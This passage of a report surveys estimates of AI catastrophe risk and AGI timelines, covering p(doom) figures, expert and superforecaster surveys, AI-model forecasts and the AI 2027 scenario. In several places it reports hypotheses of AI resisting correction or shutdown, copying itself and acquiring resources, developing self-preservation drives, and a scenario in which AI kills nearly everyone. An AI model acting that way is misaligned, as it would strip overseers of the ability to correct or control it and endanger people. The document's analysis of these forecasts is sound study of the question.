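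Other members of Congress were alarmed too, and one House Democrat said they should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But Ashley Gold and Wu found no agreement on what to do (Semafor, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Tegmark was more hopeful after the briefing, saying that concern was finally breaking through and that he wanted an AI regulator like the one the United States has for drugs (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). On 23 September Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

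### Interview figures in an economic model

Figures from interviews have also reached academic economics. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
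- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄ is the chance that, if its goals were good at first, they later go wrong and it resists correction.

Catastrophe can come through bad goals at the start or through good goals that go bad, so

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

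If all four chances are 0.5, the first term is 0.125 and the second 0.0625, which gives about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four steps. They therefore took well-known people's overall figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and chose values for the steps that give roughly the same totals. These are four of their nine rows:

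| Person | Figure on the list | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Bengio | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The steps behind a p(doom) can't be worked out from the total alone. The rows for Bengio and Amodei have nearly the same p(doom), but the chance that transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge is 25% in Bengio's row and 70% in Amodei's. Many other combinations of probabilities would fit either man's figure equally well.

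The totals are also questionable. Hinton is listed at 50%, although the newspapers of 2026 mostly quoted his 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, who considers any estimate a wild guess, is listed at below one in ten thousand and elsewhere in the paper at "a confident 0%". Altman, whom Shendruk lists only as above zero, is among the executives who have supposedly mentioned 10 to 25%. The columns also mix estimates of extinction with estimates of broader disasters, as the original interviews did.

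Growiec and Prettner call their values illustrations, tell readers not to attribute them to the people named, and decline to predict the true p(doom). Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, so they don't have to settle the odds first, much like the climate researchers who start from policies and ask when each would fail. They find that under realistic assumptions about how much people dislike risk, the planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if the chance can't be reduced to zero. That answer can change only if greater wealth keeps making people better off without limit.

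Someone could still copy the table without the note under it, a danger Kent's colleagues also feared when they overprinted their tables in red. A reader who saw only Bengio's row could easily think he had given a 50% chance to each of four events he may never have considered separately.

### Insiders with a stake

The official panels withheld a probability of catastrophe, though some of the people involved could give one. PauseAI's list includes a figure for Bengio, and Hinton advised on the February report. The panels could have published a table of contributors' individual odds for one defined event, even if a joint estimate was impossible.

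Other people gave odds, but they don't seem to have done so because the panels gave none. Hubinger was replying to a colleague's post, and there is no sign that he or the reporters had looked for odds in the official reports. The practice is also older than the panels. Shendruk recalls that the *New York Times* called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" in December 2023, more than a year before the first *International AI Safety Report* came out.

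The people who gave odds knew at least as much as those who declined to. Hubinger leads research on the problem in question, and Hinton is one of the scientists the official bodies consult. Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind declined to give a figure, but people could find one from their colleague Shane Legg, whose range Growiec and Prettner report as 5 to 50%. Several of the people who gave odds have a stake, unlike a panel. Musk and Amodei run AI companies and Hubinger works for one, while the UN panel's members serve independently of any company. Less-informed people later repeated the figures with the wrong deadline or the wrong event.

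An official figure probably would not have changed what politicians did. Sanders proposed his ban before Hubinger posted, and a senator who finds 10% intolerable would probably find 2% intolerable as well. It could have helped reporters more. If the February report had included each expert's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI by 2036, listed from lowest to highest, a journalist could have checked whether Hubinger was an outlier and more easily recognised "by 2030" as a mistake.

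## Expert surveys on the odds of AI catastrophe

Neither official assessment included its contributors' odds of an AI catastrophe, but researchers have asked thousands of other experts for theirs. The answers range from practically zero to near certainty, and the typical figure depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. These were the median odds that AI would cause human extinction:

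| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. Both groups finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out.

A median is the middle answer, and it stays the same however far apart the other answers are. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.000001%, 0.01%, 0.38%, 3% and 20%. Their median is 0.38%, but their average is 4.7%. Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about marbles and urns implies that someone who finds all five equally credible should act on the average. But the average depends mostly on the highest estimate. If that estimate rose from 20% to 90%, the average would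 rise to 19%, while the median would stay at 0.38%.

The answer format can matter even more. The institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100, from any cause. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero.

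Experts are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, admits in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still defends publishing the figures, arguing that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts they never state, and that published numbers let them say where they disagree.

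### Eight weeks of argument

The superforecasters and the experts might have disagreed because they had not listened to each other properly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who held very different views. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended them, along with others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. The institute reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

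The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Little of the concerned group's shift was due to the sceptics. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

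Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

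Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave AI around a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population: 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

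The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Eighty hours of reading is unlikely to change which starting point someone finds more natural. The gap between the two groups' estimates may also matter less for policy than it appears to, since one sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

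### How wording changes the answer

A group of 22 is too small to represent a whole profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

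Overall, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%) therefore expected things to go well but saw a serious risk of disaster.

One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause it, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The forum post *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* points out that respondents' estimates were higher for the second. Grace and colleagues often gave different wordings to different random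 groups, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves. But an outcome is easier to imagine when the question names a cause, and the respondents who read that version seem to have found the outcome more likely.

Both versions also combine extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents gave 5% or more, but objects to framing the question this way.

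A survey by researchers at University College London avoided the problem by not asking for odds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the "few powerful voices" in the public debate were representative. More than 4,000 AI researchers responded in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The survey also asked what worried respondents most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes from the replies that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry.

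This contradicts the earlier survey less than it seems to. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. An open question measures which dangers come to mind unprompted, and a question about extinction measures how people rate that danger once it is raised, but neither measures how big the danger is.

### Slow progress and rapid progress

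A single figure is hard to interpret partly because experts are answering two questions at once, how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will then be. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) separates them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked for the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row shows their answers with no assumption about speed.

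| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities, the middle figure for 2050 would imply a one in four chance of rapid progress (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). Medians from separate questions need not fit together this way, but readers can still use the table to adjust the estimate, moving from 2% to 5% if they become convinced that progress will be rapid. There is some reason to adjust upward, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and, to a lesser extent, AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

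The Forecasting Research Institute had used the same approach for biological risk in 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Evaluators can test whether AI has those abilities, so a government can use this kind of forecast to see which test results should worry it. Russell Alexander similarly asked what evidence would change the plan for the swine flu vaccine.

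The experts on the panel disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes LEAP's earlier forecasts on all subjects and attributes roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would make the median more stable, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement or the uncertainty.

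### Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026 the same institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts through Tetlock's AI forecasting project, officially called the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the project publishes the median answer from four of the most capable models, with no more than one from each family. On 10 September the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is a little above the "under 5%" that Harford reported, perhaps because the project updates its forecasts regularly.

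The models' estimates were higher overall than those of LEAP's experts, who had given 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 on a similar question. They also varied less than people's estimates do, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of five. The narrower spread may not mean much, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including published forecasts by the experts they are supposed to supplement.

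The best argument for taking the models' forecasts seriously is their record. In July 2026, a model matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But, as with human forecasters, a good record may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened. The models' clearest advantage is that they can answer hundreds of versions of a question without fatigue and repeat the exercise a week later. Each model also forecast how capable the best AI would be in six months. When each assumed a result at the high end of its own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

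Even the institute's specialists sometimes mix up the numbers. The post that launched the project attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% estimate of the chance of "human extinction", but he had spoken of things going "really, really badly". In his 2024 interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the tournament's figures for extinction caused by AI, but those were the figures for extinction from any cause. The institute also revised its first LEAP report after a reader found an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements.

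### Two surveys that seem to contradict each other

In its ninth wave, LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. LEAP then asked when the event would happen if it did happen, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. Because that figure assumes the event happens, the experts' overall chance of such an event by 2031 is about 16% (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155), not 25%. This is approximate because the median expert on one question is usually not the median expert on the other.

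Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) seem to have found much more pessimism in their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which was published in the month LEAP's survey closed. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but only in fields they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

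On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and organisations carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts put both at 12% and no risk below 5%.

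The Delphi study defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An event that killed a million people would also meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths. Yet the Delphi experts gave a single kind of risk a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, while LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance to a far smaller disaster from any use of AI.

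Part of the explanation is that the definitions don't nest as neatly as the death tolls suggest. The Delphi study also counted intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy, which could happen without any deaths or a particular financial loss. LEAP asked about an event, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked about harm over five years, which can build up gradually. They raised their financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing losses of more than $10 billion a year. A kind of fraud that causes $20 billion in losses a year would reach the new threshold in five years without any single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave the full definition, but few people who saw only the headline would have thought of fraud.

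The panels also differed. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own fields, and that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do.

Another difference is that LEAP reports medians while the Delphi study reports averages. If seven of ten experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and three give it 65%, the median is 2% but the average is 21%. The two measures differ most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues say theirs did about the chance of catastrophe.

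Asking experts to divide points among five severity levels may raise the figure further. An expert who has no idea and splits the points evenly gives catastrophe a 20% chance. The experts didn't just split their points evenly, since their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5 on the five-point scale, compared with 3 for an even split. But the format makes it easy to put a few points on every level and hard to express a chance of one in ten thousand.

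Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributes. The effect of the averages would be easiest to check, because Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

The 24 figures also can't be added up, because the categories overlap and, as Saeri and colleagues warn, the outcomes are probably correlated. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the result could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only if they were independent. The table shows only that, on the experts' averages, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the figure for the highest risk.

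### People who don't answer

All these figures come from people who were willing to give one. Saeri and colleagues sent or passed on invitations to 826 experts, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 put some risk at 20% on average and the other 663 would have put it at 2%, the average for everyone invited would be less than 6%. Medians have the same problem, because when more than half of a group doesn't respond, the group's true median could be anything.

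Researchers know little about how people who don't answer these surveys differ from those who do. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but two researchers of the same age and in the same field can have very different views on extinction, and the more worried one may be more likely to open the survey email.

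People interested in the subject tend to give high estimates. At a February 2026 gathering for people who work on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it. In a comment on *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests that people who report very low odds may "disagree with the frame". People who reject the question altogether are even less likely to answer a survey.

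Experts who withhold a number do not all have a low one in mind. Yann LeCun does, but Demis Hassabis declined to give a figure while calling the risk probably non-negligible, and Geoffrey Hinton publicly quoted a lower figure than he believed. Anonymous surveys should at least reduce understatement like Hinton's.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

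The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts.

That might help, but his survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sceptics of 2023 spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views. Field's sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from his own fellowship programme. They knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning, so either side could say the other knew too little.

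The two clusters overlap more than you would expect from their labels. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and often hears estimates of 25% could reasonably hold both views.

Surveys can include people who won't give a number by asking them for a comparison instead. In a 2026 survey of American national security professionals, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The question bears directly on whether to keep pushing, but the result doesn't show how dangerous respondents think AI is.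 Someone who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5% gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 30% and would accept 20%. The institute's full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

Surveys have not yet replaced the odds that individuals give. Axios reported the Delphi percentages on 27 July 2026, but six weeks later it put Evan Hubinger's figure in context by citing Hinton, Musk and Amodei. LEAP's experts had also answered by then, and citing their median would have given readers information that the three famous names did not. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the death of all humans within ten years, while the median LEAP expert gave 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

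## Dates for advanced AI from experts, forecasters and company leaders

Some forecasts of AI progress can be checked every year, whereas nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of human extinction. Many of the people who give dates for advanced AI have also predicted its test scores, medals and solved problems, and some of those results are now known. Outsiders can therefore compare the experts' accuracy with that of the company leaders whose dates reached the public first.

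### Who names a year

Company leaders give the earliest dates. Their predictions for human-level AI range from 2026 to 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the first results of the LEAP survey of experts. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. It uses its own definition because Anthropic's forecast was too vague to prove right or wrong.

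The official bodies don't name a year. The *International AI Safety Report* set out four scenarios for 2030 without odds, and the UN panel's outlook has no date. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years instead of naming one. On the forecasting website Metaculus, nearly 2,000 people have answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away.

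LEAP's experts expect AGI later, according to an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

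The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI comes this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

An earlier LEAP question asked experts to predict how the panel would vote, but Wladawsky-Berger reported the result as the average expert seeing only a 23% chance of the panel's fastest scenario by 2030. An expert could be certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose that scenario and still think it had almost no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute made the same mistake in its first LEAP report and later corrected it.

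### Two dates from one survey

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows how much a date can depend on the question. They asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which they called "full automation of labour". The 50% date for that was 2116.

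An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The date given for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the people asked about every job had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about one that machines would take over last. It is easier to imagine a machine failing at a specific job than at "every task".

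The 2023 survey produced dates of 2047 and 2116, which were 13 and 48 years earlier than the 2060 and 2164 from the survey about a year before. A government that asked "the experts" in 2023 for a date could have received one within its officials' careers or one after their deaths, and either would have been an accurate report of the survey.

### How AI 2027 got its date

The best-known date of recent years comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading American company in early 2027, speeds up research on its successors, and within about a year far surpasses people at every mental task. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against China and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and develops AI that shares its goals.

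Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story is set in 2027 because that was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they began work in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, and that more training on long projects might be enough. The group finished the mathematical timelines model that it published with the story much later. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the group mostly used the model to explain its reasoning, not to choose the year.

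The model starts from "time horizons", measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. If an AI has a time horizon of two hours, it succeeds half the time at coding tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model turns this into a date in three steps:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons into the future.
2. Decide how long a horizon AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding.
3. Estimate how long AI would then take to automate the rest of AI research and reach AGI.

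The first step depends heavily on whether the trend speeds up. Suppose the horizon is one hour now and the next doubling takes six months. A horizon of about 2,000 hours, a working year, is 11 doublings away. If every doubling takes six months, reaching it takes five and a half years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching it takes less than three and a half years, and the horizon becomes infinite after five (6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months). If each takes 15% less, the horizon becomes infinite after three years and four months. At that rate, it hardly matters which horizon someone chooses in the second step, because the curve passes all of them within months.

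Lifland thinks the trend must speed up eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no limit to its horizon. In the original model he put 45% on a steady trend, 45% on one that speeds up and 10% on one that slows down. He estimated how fast it would speed up partly from the fit with past data and partly from his own sense of how much easier it is to get from hundred-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. He names the difficulty of setting this number as one of the method's two biggest limitations. Two people who accept all the measurements can still arrive at dates decades apart.

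### A most likely year read as a prediction

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but both still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. These views are consistent, because someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2031.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* mistakenly implied that the group had been confident of 2027. After the group released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the new model's later dates with the year the group had earlier called most likely. They also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the site labelled them as based on Lifland's assumptions. The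 *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

Climate researchers had similarly mistaken RCP8.5 for a forecast, but nobody had given that pathway a probability. AI 2027 came with probabilities, stated its uncertainty several times, and included a second ending partly to avoid seeming too sure of the first, but its title was more memorable than any of this. Lifland accepts that the title helped fix readers' attention on that year, though he thinks many people rightly learned from it that AGI could come soon.

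The authors' medians for AGI have moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's forecast dates moved earlier five times in a row before moving later. Forecasters who expect to change a forecast should do so immediately, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that he was slow to adjust, though a few real surprises could produce the same pattern.

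Both authors changed their forecasts again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still. It gives most weight to a new measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI.

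In the simple version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If uplift is already 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months. Nobody has measured uplift well enough to rule out either value.

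Kokotajlo was struck that the calculations based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the assumptions for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. They clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Some of them had already been making that assumption, although the published notes had implied the opposite. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down would therefore expect later dates than theirs.

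The authors have also graded the scenario itself, and estimate that AI is progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. If progress continues at 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their political predictions were less accurate. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, and their largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. These errors matter because the ending in which nearly everyone dies depends on a race between governments.

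### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more objective test because participants did not score their own forecasts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
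| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The climate questions suggest that the experts may have been closer because they expect more of the technologies they work on, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters there too, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

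Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change. Their combined forecasts did much better than individual ones. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So a forecast from the general public is probably a poor substitute for an expert's, but a superforecaster's is about as good, at least for questions about the next few years.

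Later forecasters were about right on AI test scores for 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a record of an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase the experts had predicted by the end of the year.

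It isn't clear how far such misses should move the dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to predict higher test scores. But Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away because he doubts that test scores measure progress towards it. Faster progress on tests therefore gives him little reason to change his date. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results can't show whose p(doom) to trust either.

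### A company leader against the panels

One company leader's forecast can be compared directly with those of the panels. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving another, within "a year or year and a half". He gave this timeline but declined to give a p(doom) because it would imply too much precision.

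That June, the Clay institute's president gave no date but said that we are "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. LEAP put the question to its panel in August and September. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently. The median forecast there was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

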